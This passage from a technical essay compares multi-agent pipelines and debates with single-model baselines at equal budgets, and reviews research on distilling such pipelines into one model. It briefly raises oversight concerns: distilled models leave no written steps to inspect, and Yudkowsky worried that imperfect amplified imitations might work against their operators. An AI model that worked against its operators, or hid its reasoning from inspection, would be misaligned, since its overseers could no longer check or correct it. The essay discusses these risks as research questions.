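Developers can also add sequential work by adding layers instead of text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can solve the route problem, even on maps with one-way roads, if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would double the layers needed. Widening a model of fixed depth is a much worse option, since the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

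A looped transformer gets its extra depth by running the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), it can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. The loops must run one after another, which limits how much latency training can remove, even though they leave no text to inspect.

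### When a fast model can absorb a slow procedure

Some procedures look sequential only because of the way they are written down. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study when a network can absorb such a procedure into its weights. They start from a slow procedure that can call a model many times but cannot change the model's weights. A second model internalises the procedure if it gives the same output in less time on every input.

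Both models must belong to the same class, such as networks of the same design and size. Ordinary distillation has no such restriction. The definition therefore covers only the saving from learned steps, not the saving from using a smaller model.

For a written chain, let *r*(*n*) be the time the model takes to process *n* tokens and produce the next one. A chain of *T* tokens then takes at least

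*r*(*n*) + *r*(*n* + 1) + … + *r*(*n* + *T* − 1)

while the internalised model takes *r*(*n*). On paper this is a saving of at least a factor of *T* if longer inputs never take less time. In practice the key-value cache makes the later terms much smaller than the first, so the saving is smaller too, especially after a long prompt.

Tsilivis and colleagues also give a definition looser than exact agreement on every input, in which the two systems need only have nearly the same average loss on a given distribution of questions. Most of the cases they consider meet only this looser definition, which allows the fast model to fail on unusual questions.

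Their main experiments used counters, which add each number in a series to a running total and keep only the remainder after division by *n*, as a clock does with hours. The team trained transformers to report the final remainder after 15, 20 or 25 numbers. They trained some networks on only the final answer and others on every intermediate remainder. For a third set, they started with every intermediate remainder and gradually removed them from the training examples.

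Four-layer networks that wrote out every remainder succeeded, even on inputs from a different distribution, while those trained only on final answers failed. The third method often produced networks that answered immediately and almost perfectly on familiar inputs, but far fewer of them succeeded on the shifted inputs than of the networks that wrote out their steps. In the two runs plotted step by step, accuracy on shifted inputs fell as more of the written steps disappeared.

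Four layers can handle 25 additions because the additions don't have to happen in order. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the pair totals in pairs, and so on, takes only five rounds. The networks seem to have learned some parallel shortcut, since wide networks internalised the task more often than deep ones with the same number of weights, and 25-layer networks did poorly. This is compatible with the limit on sequential work, because the steps that training removed never had to be done in sequence.

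Networks internalised the counters for *n* = 11 and *n* = 13, which are prime, less often than those for 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can run a counter with a number of layers proportional to log *T* and a width proportional to the sum of the prime-power factors of *n*. For *n* = 12, the network can track the remainders for 4 and 3 separately, so the sum is 7, whereas for *n* = 11 it is 11. The researchers conjecture that smaller representations are easier to learn, and speculate that procedures which parallelise more easily are also easier to internalise.

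They also prove that internalisation can succeed completely on one task, which is to decide whether the number of ones at *k* hidden positions in a string of *d* bits is odd. Under a standard model of gradient-based learning, this is very hard to learn from final answers alone. Their simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write the running result after each hidden position, and training then removes these results one at a time. After *k* phases, the transformer answers every input correctly in one step. The total training time is polynomial in *d*.

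The proof relies on a simplification in which a fixed part of the network already converts a sum into "odd" or "even", so training only has to find the positions. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason why the losses they saw on unusual inputs in experiments do not appear in the theorem.

As a less drastic option, they also trained a single model on chains of every length, with a hint indicating how long the answer should be. The model could then answer immediately or write the full chain, and it did better on unusual inputs when it wrote the full chain. A developer could reduce inference cost by having such a model write out steps only for unfamiliar questions, if there were a reliable way to recognise them.

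### How iterated amplification avoids the full tree

Iterated amplification distils a deep pipeline one level at a time, instead of running the whole call tree on every training question. After the first round, the model approximates a tree of depth 1. In the second round, this model answers the subquestions, so the merged answers approximate a tree of depth 2. After *d* rounds, the model approximates a tree of depth *d*.

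With three parts per split, each question takes five calls per round. One question in each of six rounds therefore takes 30 calls, while a full tree of depth 6 takes 1,457. At depth 20, the rounds take 100 calls and the full tree takes about 7 billion. Training requires many questions. With 10,000 per round, six rounds take 300,000 calls and cost $1,620 at the bakery's prices. Running the full depth-6 tree on 10,000 questions would cost about $78,700. Both figures exclude the cost of the training itself.

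The comparison assumes that each new model can do in one short run what the previous round's tree did in five. If the task needs more sequential steps as it deepens, the model has to write more, and later rounds take more compute. Each round's questions must also prepare the model for the subquestions it will receive in the next round. The counter experiments suggest that a distilled model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar subquestions.

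Errors can also accumulate. Suppose that after each round the new model gets a share *ε* of questions wrong that its training tree would have got right, and that a share *f* of wrong sub-answers spoils the merged answer. With *b* parts per split, the error rate after round *t* is approximately

*eₜ* = *ε* + *bf eₜ*₋₁

If each split has three parts (*b* = 3), *ε* is 0.1% and every wrong sub-answer spoils the result, the error rate could reach 36% after six rounds. If the merge catches five out of six wrong sub-answers, the rate levels off at 0.2%. It levels off only when *bf* is below 1, where *f* is the fraction of wrong sub-answers that the merge lets through. With three parts per split, *f* must be below one third.

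Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He doubted that the good intentions of the original people would survive in imperfect imitations of a system that was itself built from imperfect imitations. Christiano replied in the same essay that he expected such imitations to make many mistakes, but hoped to arrange the training so that the mistakes would make the system less capable without making it work against its operators.

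They also discussed AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned in similar rounds. It used a slow search to choose moves, trained its network to predict the search's choices, and then searched again with the better network. In Go, the result of each game shows whether the network has improved. Yudkowsky pointed out that amplification has no such outside check, so it can't exceed what the original agent would conclude if it thought long enough. Christiano accepted this but thought people would eventually reach good enough answers.

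### The exchange over competitiveness

Yudkowsky also thought a safe method could be perhaps 20 times slower than its rivals, but not a million times slower, because other AI projects would overtake it. The larger figure came from a scheme that trained a million predictors and compared their outputs. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and added that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". By Christiano's standard, the bakery pipeline's penalty of 5.4 is uncomfortable, and the penalty of 10.8 from distilling into a cheaper model is too high.

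In the comments below the essay, a participant defending amplification suggested that when a person solves a problem through a flash of insight, the tree could replace the insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions. Another commenter objected that this gives up on competing on speed. The reply was that "the hypothetical amplification process is not intended to be competitive". A less efficient tree may need more rounds of training, but the model's learning speed probably limits the pace more, and only a few nodes of the tree ever run at once.

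The objector then argued that branches of a search often need to use what other branches have learned. A game-playing program that searches ahead might improve its judgement in one branch, and that improvement would help in the others, but separate, short-lived calls can't easily share it. The defender replied that a branch could rerun another entire branch whenever it needed the result. This repetition would waste a huge amount of compute in a real pipeline, but it uses none in a hypothetical tree.

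If a single model can learn what the reasoning tree would have concluded, using that model instead avoids the cost and latency of running the tree. A developer who keeps the pipeline in service still has both.

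## Experiments that give both designs the same budget

If a pipeline gives better answers than one quick call, the cause might be the splitting, the extra tokens, or both. A single model also improves with a larger budget, because it can reason for longer or answer several times and take a vote. Researchers have mostly run equal-budget comparisons on debates and other multi-agent systems, and less often on plain task splitting.

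### What a single model can do with the same money

For the $0.027 that its pipeline costs, the bakery could buy 18 quick calls and pick the contract that most of them name, a method called self-consistency. The 18 calls can run in parallel, so the vote takes about half a second, compared with 9 seconds for the pipeline. The method needs answers that a program can count, such as the name of a contract, so it doesn't work directly on essays.

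Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out a rule for such comparisons. A single-model baseline that does as well on the same budget or a smaller one is enough to show that communication between calls brings no gain. Showing a gain requires outperforming a single-model baseline whose budget is at least as large.

A study by Choi and colleagues, later reanalysed, shows how much the baseline matters. Five debaters first answered alone and then read one another's answers. Across 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a simple vote over the debaters' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, about three points more than the debate. The vote must also take less compute, because the debate generates the same first answers and then adds a discussion.

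### Nine studies and 516 configurations

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies and compared each with the single-model baselines reported in the same study. The differences below are in percentage points of accuracy, and a negative number means the multi-agent system did worse.

| Single-model baseline | Comparisons | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
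| One pass | 358 | −3.2 |
| Several samples and a vote | 360 | −5.1 |
| Same thinking tokens or same number of iterations | 114 | −1.2 |
| The two rows above combined | 474 | −4.2 |

Multi-agent systems surprisingly trail even a single pass, but most of that deficit comes from one study. Zhang and colleagues contributed 180 of the 358 comparisons in the first row, with a mean of −5.8. Without those comparisons, the average deficit is about half a point. The combined figure in the last row depends less on that study and is −2.9 without it.

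In the third row, where resources match, the mean deficit for multi-agent systems is close to zero (−1.2 points), but the row covers only two studies. In 16 of its comparisons, each system had just 100 thinking tokens, too few for a useful chain of reasoning, and multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points. Without those 16, the mean is about −2.7.

Of 123 multi-agent results that beat a single pass and also had a sampled baseline, 53 failed to beat that baseline. Only 15 of those 53 had beaten the single pass by clearly more than chance would explain, so many of the apparent wins were probably noise. Among the 474 comparisons in the last row, the multi-agent system was clearly worse in 171 and clearly better in 35, and the other 268 were too close to call.

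Results for the same system can also differ between studies. MAS-Orchestra, in which a trained model decides how to assign work to other models, beat a single pass by 12.5 points in the paper that introduced it and by 1.2 points in a later study. The later study also found that it scored 2.4 points below a vote over sampled answers. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

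Sajjadi Mohammadabadi assembled the nine studies by hand, without a systematic search, and six of them are sceptical audits. The mean of −4.2 therefore describes only these studies, not how multi-agent systems perform in general.

### The price in dollars

Only one study in the collection, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, recorded dollar costs that the audit could use. It covers 107 configurations on five benchmarks. The vote in the table uses five samples, and the last two columns give the median cost of the multi-agent systems as a multiple of each baseline's cost.

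| Benchmark | One pass | Vote | Multi-agent | Cost against one pass | Cost against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 71.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 16.8% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 31.0% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 73.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 10.9 | 1.9 |
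| SMFR (specialist agent tasks) | 29.2% | 35.1% | 32.9% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| All | 45.5% | 48.9% | 44.8% | 8.1 | 1.6 |

A single pass and the multi-agent systems have almost the same average accuracy, so the multiple of 8.1 is close to a competitiveness penalty measured in money. It is larger than the 5.4 in the invented bakery example, even though the single model here had no special training. The vote is a stronger baseline than the single pass. It was at least as accurate as the multi-agent system and cheaper in 51 of the 105 comparisons with usable costs. The multi-agent system was more accurate and cheaper in 7, and more accurate but more expensive in 19.

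These accuracy figures are somewhat biased toward the single model, because Jwalapuram and colleagues published only the best score from several runs for both baselines. A typical run would score lower. The bias affects the accuracy comparison more than the cost multiples.

### A debate against sixteen votes

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own comparison, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds, used 19,571 tokens per question and got 56.7% right. Voting over 16 independent samples used 13,982 tokens per question and got 58.1% right. The debate used 40% more tokens and scored slightly lower, but with 250 questions the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points. The result rules out a large advantage for debate on this test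 but not a small one.

A mixture of agents, in which a second layer of calls combines the answers from the first, did worse. It finished 7.2 points below the vote at equal tokens, and here the interval (−11.8 to −2.8) excludes zero.

Two further checks suggest that the debaters gained little from each other's arguments. Stopping after the first round and voting would have saved 78.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, a difference well within chance. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages between debaters with messages about unrelated questions, accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than in the real debate.

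Discussion made the debaters agree, but all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. This is a serious drawback for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

A simple model explains how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a debater with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *u*, and a debater with the right answer switches away from it with probability *v*. If a share *p* of debaters is right, that share changes in one round by

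(1 − *p*)*u* − *pv*

Debate lowers accuracy whenever the initial accuracy *p* is above *u*/(*u* + *v*), where *u* is the share of wrong answers that become right and *v* is the share of right answers that become wrong. With *u* at 30% and *v* at 10%, the threshold is 75%. Debaters who start at 60% improve to 66%, while those who start at 80% slip to 78%. The second group gets worse even though a wrong answer is three times as likely to change as a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The model assumes that the switching rates stay the same however many peers are right, which is probably not true of real debates.

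Agreement also weakens the final vote. If the correctness of *K* answers has a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the answers reduce chance variation only as much as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five debaters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent voters. Meanwhile, their debate uses as many tokens as 22 independent samples. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and one sample is right 55% of the time. To match the 22-sample vote, each debater would have to be right about 60% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.5.

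The experiment could not test spending the budget on longer reasoning, because Llama 3.1 8B has no thinking mode and used slightly fewer tokens when prompted to think more.

### Equal thinking on questions with several steps

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared designs, including some that actually split the task. They used questions from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require the model to connect several facts. From MuSiQue they kept only questions with four linked steps. They tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

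They expected the single model to win, for a reason that comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model has in view, including its own earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that one pipeline call passes to the next. Because the pipeline derives *M* from *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

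where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. An ideal single model could write the pipeline's messages to itself and then answer from them exactly as the pipeline does. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the pipeline's.

The inequality is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader with unlimited computation. A real model may miss a fact in a long context or use a short note more effectively than the full text it came from. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for debates whose participants all receive the same prompt, and points out that it does not imply a ranking of real systems at equal tokens. That ranking has to come from experiments.

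In Tran and Kiela's sequential pipeline, a planner lists the fewest steps it can, a separate call carries out each step, and a last call assembles the answer. Each worker sees the question, the plan and the earlier outputs, but not the reasoning behind those outputs. A parallel version gives independent subtasks to separate workers. Of the three other designs, one assigns roles such as solver and sceptic, one uses a debate, and one has a judge choose among independent answers. Each design splits a fixed budget of thinking tokens among its workers, while the single model gets the entire budget in one call. The table shows mean accuracy over all four models and both benchmarks at three of the six budgets.

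| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers with a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single call leads every other design by at least three points. At 10,000 tokens, the largest budget, the roles, debate and judge designs have caught up, but the two designs that split the task are still about three to four points behind. Those two are the most relevant to the question of decomposed pipelines.

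The budgets are ceilings, and the designs used different shares of them. On FRAMES, with a ceiling of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens in a single call and was right 26.3% of the time. The roles design used 4,850 and was right 27.1% of the time, and the judge design used 5,571 and was right 26.3% of the time. Designs with similar accuracy under the same high ceiling can therefore differ about fourfold in the tokens they use.

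The thinking-token count also excludes the prompts, in which the sequential workers reread the question, the plan and the earlier outputs. A provider would bill for those tokens, so the comparison favors the pipeline, at least if the buyer pays list prices.

There is little evidence in the runs with the two open models that splitting a question into short steps saves tokens, though in principle it could if each step needed only a little thought. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the sequential pipeline used fewer thinking tokens than the single call in only one case (907 against 916). With the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue at a ceiling of 1,000 tokens, the pipeline used 788 thinking tokens and was right 32.0% of the time, while the single call used 519 and was right 40.7% of the time.

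### Weak points in the thinking-budget test

The pipelines' lead at 100 tokens is partly due to unequal token use. Google describes Gemini's budget setting as guidance, and the model can exceed it. On MuSiQue with a nominal budget of 100, the sequential pipeline scored 39.3% and the single call 30.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens were 320 for the pipeline and 84 for the single call.

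At larger budgets, by contrast, Gemini often stopped thinking long before the limit in a single call. Tran and Kiela tried a longer prompt that instructed the model to consider ambiguities and alternative interpretations before answering. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 33.1% to 35.4% on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, but it generally didn't help the open models. A single model may need extra prompting to use its budget, and a baseline without such prompting can be too weak.

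In an exception to the main result, debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on MuSiQue than the plain single call at all six budgets. At 5,000 tokens, debate reached 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the plain call and 45.5% for the single call with the longer prompt. Debate seems to have got this model to do useful work it didn't do in the plain call, and the longer prompt gave much of the same benefit.

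The two designs also fail on partly different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly with both the single call and the sequential pipeline, 124 only with the single call and 72 only with the pipeline. Always choosing the correct answer when either design gave one would raise accuracy from the single call's 33% to 39%, but would require running both. The pipeline explored about twice as many people, places and other entities. This helped when the single call had stopped too early, but hurt when the pipeline strayed from the question or dropped a correct answer while assembling the final one.

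A pipeline that plans as it goes may have an additional weakness. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026), nearly every model scored lower at choosing the next step of a partly finished mathematical solution than at writing a complete plan. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0 out of 100 for the next step and 85.1 for the complete plan, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.4 and 84.0. The size of the gap means little because the two tests use different scoring methods. Newer models may well plan better.

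Other studies also found that more structure does not guarantee better answers. Li and colleagues tested planning, reflection and two kinds of debate on one model with 7 billion weights and reached that conclusion. Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, held the number of iterations equal on tasks that require tools. According to the figures Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted, a centrally coordinated team solved 50.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, while a single agent solved 52.2%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the team scored 27.8% and the single agent 34.4%. Tran and Kiela summarise the study as finding that teams helped mainly when the underlying model was weak or the setting difficult, and that the benefit shrank or reversed as models improved.

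### When the evidence is split between calls

Several calls have an obvious advantage if each one has information that the others lack, though each piece may be useless alone. If three people each hold one random bit, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd, any two of them can only guess, but all three together can work it out. Communication can then add information that one participant could not get by thinking longer.

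Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five debaters choose between four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured a decoy. Each also saw two of six other facts, which favoured the right candidate. If the debaters shared their private facts, the group had enough information to choose correctly.

| Method | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 5 calls with partial evidence | 3,965 | 7.7% |
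| Vote over 30 calls with partial evidence | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate with partial evidence | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| One call with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |

At nearly equal tokens, the debate beat the vote by 17 points, so exchanging messages made a difference. Adding more votes lowered accuracy because each call saw evidence that pointed to the decoy. But the debate still did worse than random guessing (25%) and a sham debate with irrelevant messages (24.8%). All the debaters mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

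One call with all the evidence was far more accurate than splitting it up, and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Splitting the evidence therefore makes sense only when it can't all go in one prompt, for example because it is confidential or too long. The test used a small model and an artificial puzzle designed to mislead, so stronger models may share facts more reliably.

### When something outside the debate can check the answers

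A checker can make discussion useful by blocking changes for the worse. In the switching model above, let a checker accept a share *a* of changes to a right answer and a share *e* of changes to a wrong one. Accuracy then rises in that round if

*e* < (*u*/*v*) × ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *a*

The debaters whose accuracy fell from 80% to 78% had *u* = 30% and *v* = 10%. With a checker that accepted 90% of good changes, their accuracy would rise instead of falling as long as the checker accepted fewer than 67.5% of bad ones, so even a mediocre checker would be enough.

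Models are often mediocre checkers. Kuang and colleagues found that even commercial models were less than 65% accurate at judging whether a worked solution was correct. In the same example, a checker that is right 65% of the time on both kinds of change would turn the loss of 2 points per round into a gain of about 1 point. But each check uses tokens that could instead generate more samples for a vote.

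Software tests and calculators are much more reliable. A multi-agent system that experts built for the SMFR benchmark scored 96.5% on 588 questions for $555, or about 94 cents per question. The five-sample vote scored 57.0%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the gap mainly to specialised tools and checks that the single model didn't have. A fair test would give both designs the same tools, since a single model can also write a program, run the tests and try again.

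### Different models and damaged contexts

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of different models might do better. Zhang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B in several debate designs. In one design, the mixture averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for the better of the two models alone. In another, the mixture scored 74.0%, below the 75.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. Zhang and colleagues reported no compute for these runs and compared them only with a single pass, so it isn't clear how a vote using the same compute would have scored.

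Wunderlich and colleagues give the most direct evidence for communication between copies of one model. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B, debate scored 70.0% and a mixture of agents 71.4%, while a ten-sample vote scored 68.7%. They compared the designs at similar compute, read from a plot of accuracy against cost, but did not match compute on each question. The advantage is small, but this test used a larger model than the one in which debate lost to the vote, and four times as many questions.

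A pipeline may also help when the single model can't make good use of its context. Tran and Kiela simulated this by damaging the reasoning that Qwen3-30B had just written and making the model answer from the damaged text. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential pipeline did clearly better at 70%. Masking the tokens produced a similar reversal. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the pipeline was never clearly better. Separate steps seem to protect against misleading text more than against missing text. However, random tokens are a crude substitute for a long, confusing document, so the experiment doesn't establish how long a context must be before splitting it helps.

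If a document is too long for one call, an equal-budget comparison with a single call is impossible. Splitting the document needn't add much input. Twenty calls that each read a different 100,000-token portion, plus 1,000 tokens of instructions, process 1% more input than the document contains. If each of 20 calls in a debate could read the whole document, together they would process about 20 times as much input. The saving depends on portions that can be understood separately, so the problem of evidence that is useful only when combined applies here too.

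### The single model had no training on the pipeline

None of these studies trained the single model on the pipeline's outputs, so the results don't show how much compute a distilled model would need to do the same work. Training could also change the ranking, since a single model might catch up with a winning pipeline after learning from its answers. A pipeline that loses to a vote on the same budget might still produce useful training examples. A developer could also distil the results of the vote without building the pipeline. Tran and Kiela's pipelines split each question only once, so their results don't cover deep call trees either.

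## Experiments that turn a pipeline into one model or one call

The simplest way to replace a pipeline is to run it on many questions, keep only the final answers and train a model to give those answers directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) with four methods that improve answers by generating intermediate text. Llama-2-70B-chat was both teacher and student, so none of the savings come from using a smaller model.

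The team assumed it had no correct answers for its training questions, so it selected training data by consistency. For short factual answers, it ran the method several times on each question and kept the majority answer, dropping questions without a majority. For choosing the better of two texts, it swapped their order and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. It then trained the model on the questions and final answers, without the intermediate text.

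Rephrase and Respond uses one call to restate the question and a second to answer it. System 2 Attention also makes two calls, one to rewrite the prompt without irrelevant or leading material and one to answer the rewritten version. Branch-Solve-Merge, which resembles the bakery's pipeline, judges pairs of chatbot replies. One call lists criteria, parallel calls score the replies on each criterion, and a last step averages the scores. Chain of thought uses only one call, but the model writes out its steps.

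| Method and task | Quick answer | Full method | Distilled model | Tokens written, full method | Tokens written, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| System 2 Attention, questions with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
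| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| Chain of thought, school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

In three of the five rows, the distilled model beats the method that produced its training data. Filtering that data is part of the reason, since a student trained on unfiltered answers reached 87.5% on the last-letter task instead of 98.0%. Training on the task itself also helped. A student trained only on the model's own quick answers, filtered in the same way, reached 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement on this task needed no second call. On coin flips, the same control scored 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model, which suggests that the improvement there came from the two-call method.

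The full method changed its verdict in 30.4% of cases when the two replies swapped places, while the distilled judge did so in 12.2%. The gap is less surprising given that every training example had passed this same test.

The saving on the judging task depends heavily on what is counted. Written tokens fell by a factor of about 530, but Yu and colleagues put the cost of Branch-Solve-Merge at only five to six times that of an ordinary judgement, and both designs have to read the replies before judging them. If the replies and instructions come to 1,000 tokens and the pipeline makes six calls, then at the bakery's prices the pipeline costs $0.033, about 16 times as much as the distilled judge at $0.002.

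### The mathematics problems that did not distil

Distilling chain of thought clearly failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 7.6% to 52.8%, but the distilled model scored only 7.1%, or 7.4% with a vote over ten samples.

Poor training answers can't explain a fall that large, because about 57% of the voted answers were right, far above the student's accuracy. The team also didn't cut the training short. It ran for 5,000 steps, compared with 600 for the judging task.

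Branch-Solve-Merge was the method that distilled well, even though it makes several calls and writes almost eight times as much text as chain of thought, so the number of calls and the volume of text were poor predictors of success. A more likely explanation is that the criteria in the judging task are independent of one another, so a network can weigh them in parallel. A mathematics problem often needs the result of one step before the next can begin, and a model can do only a limited amount of sequential work per token. Yu and colleagues leave open exactly when distillation works. They note that other researchers had done better by removing the written steps gradually, but still hadn't matched the accuracy of written reasoning.

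For a cautious developer, these results are mixed. Training most easily removed the steps that a model could skip without much harm. Where the steps were essential, the single model had to keep writing them, so a reader could still inspect them.

### One model that plays every role

In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained single student models to write out a whole collaboration between agents in one run, switching between roles and tools as a multi-agent system would across many calls.

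Their training has two stages. In the first, existing multi-agent systems solve tasks, the researchers convert the records into continuous runs like those they want from a single model, and the student learns to reproduce them. In the second, the student attempts tasks whose results can be checked, and reinforcement learning makes its successful behaviour more likely. The project's website, OPPO PersonalAI Lab's *Chain-of-Agents* (2025), offers students with 7 and 32 billion weights for web research and programming, and with 3 and 7 billion for questions that combine several facts.

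The team reports record results on web and programming benchmarks. The paper's abstract describes most multi-agent systems as computationally inefficient, but gives no figure for the saving. Judging by the design, the student probably saves more on reading than on writing, because it still writes the working of each role. It also still has to stop whenever it uses a tool, so searches and program runs still cause delays.

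This form of distillation keeps the intermediate text, but the second stage trains the model to produce correct results, which may make its intermediate steps diverge from those of the original pipeline.

### Distilling a debate among five copies

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distilled debates into single models. Five copies of a teacher model answered each question, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over up to three rounds. Another call summarised the outcome. The main teacher was Qwen3-32B, and most students had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights.

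The training set contained about 342,000 questions, drawn from three mathematics collections and a set of medical exam questions, and about 2 million correct lines of reasoning from the debates. A separate large model compared each debater's answer with the known correct answer. The researchers prioritized reasoning in which a debater corrected an initial mistake after criticism.

They tried three ways of teaching the student:

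- Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce a successful debater's reasoning, followed by the answer.
- Data augmentation shows the student up to three correct solutions to the same problem. A larger model picks solutions that take different routes.
- Process-aware distillation first trains a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. The student then writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely.

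In the last method, an answer with score *R* gets a weight of

(*R* − *μ*)/*σ*

where *μ* is the mean score of the group and *σ* its standard deviation. An answer therefore counts as good only in comparison with the student's other attempts at the same question.

On average, distillation improved the single model's performance by 4.8%, but the model performed slightly worse than the full debate. Process-aware distillation gave the most consistent gains, while the results of the other two methods varied across datasets.

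Luo and colleagues say that the students keep the efficiency of a single model, but their main results are accuracies and quality scores, with no token counts or latencies to compare the student with the debate. Measurements of other debates suggest how large the saving might be. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate, which also had five participants and three rounds, used 22.4 times as many tokens as one independent answer. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which tests shrinking a debate's history by turning it into images, reports that ordinary text debates took 59,200 to 78,900 input tokens. Reading that many tokens would cost 12 to 16 cents at the bakery's prices.

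A student model whose output was no longer than one independent answer would use about 95% fewer tokens than a debate like Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's. Its output might well be longer, because checking intermediate results takes extra tokens, and the score an automatic judge gave models for such checking rose from 2.41 before training to 4.07 after process-aware distillation.

### How much of the gain came from the debate

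Gains varied among the students included in the 4.8% average. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which come from different model families than the teacher, gained more than the Qwen students did. Among the Qwen students, the largest gained the least. When Luo and colleagues replaced the debate with AgentVerse, another multi-agent design, Qwen3-8B improved only from 88.17% to at most 88.53% on GSM8K and from 59.65% to at most 59.85% on the medical questions.

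Students much weaker than Qwen3-32B could presumably learn a good deal from its ordinary answers, without any debate. The paper includes a relevant control, self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own attempts without a debate or a larger teacher. On GSM8K, this cheaper method gained 0.99%, about three-fifths of the 1.62% gained by process-aware distillation.

The team also trained students on debates with 10 and 20 participants. The 0.6-billion-weight student did not improve with more than five participants and sometimes got worse, perhaps because it could not learn from longer and more varied reasoning. The 8-billion-weight student improved modestly, with smaller gains at each increase. By the debate formula, if *r* is 0.5, a three-round debate uses as many tokens as 35 independent answers with five participants and 440 with 20.

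Luo and colleagues' results hardly support their further conclusion that the size of the process reward model matters more than the size of the student. For the smallest student, replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion one left average GSM8K accuracy at 42.63% and changed the medical score from 32.47% to 32.40%. For the larger student, the same change added 0.07 points to GSM8K accuracy and 0.14 to the medical score.

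### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

On test questions from the same source as the training data, *AgentArk*'s students gained 4–6% on average, with a largest single gain of 30%. On questions from other sources, they gained 1–3% on average, with a largest single gain of 7%. A user with unfamiliar questions would therefore get less than half the usual benefit from the distilled model. The debate itself does not depend on this training data.

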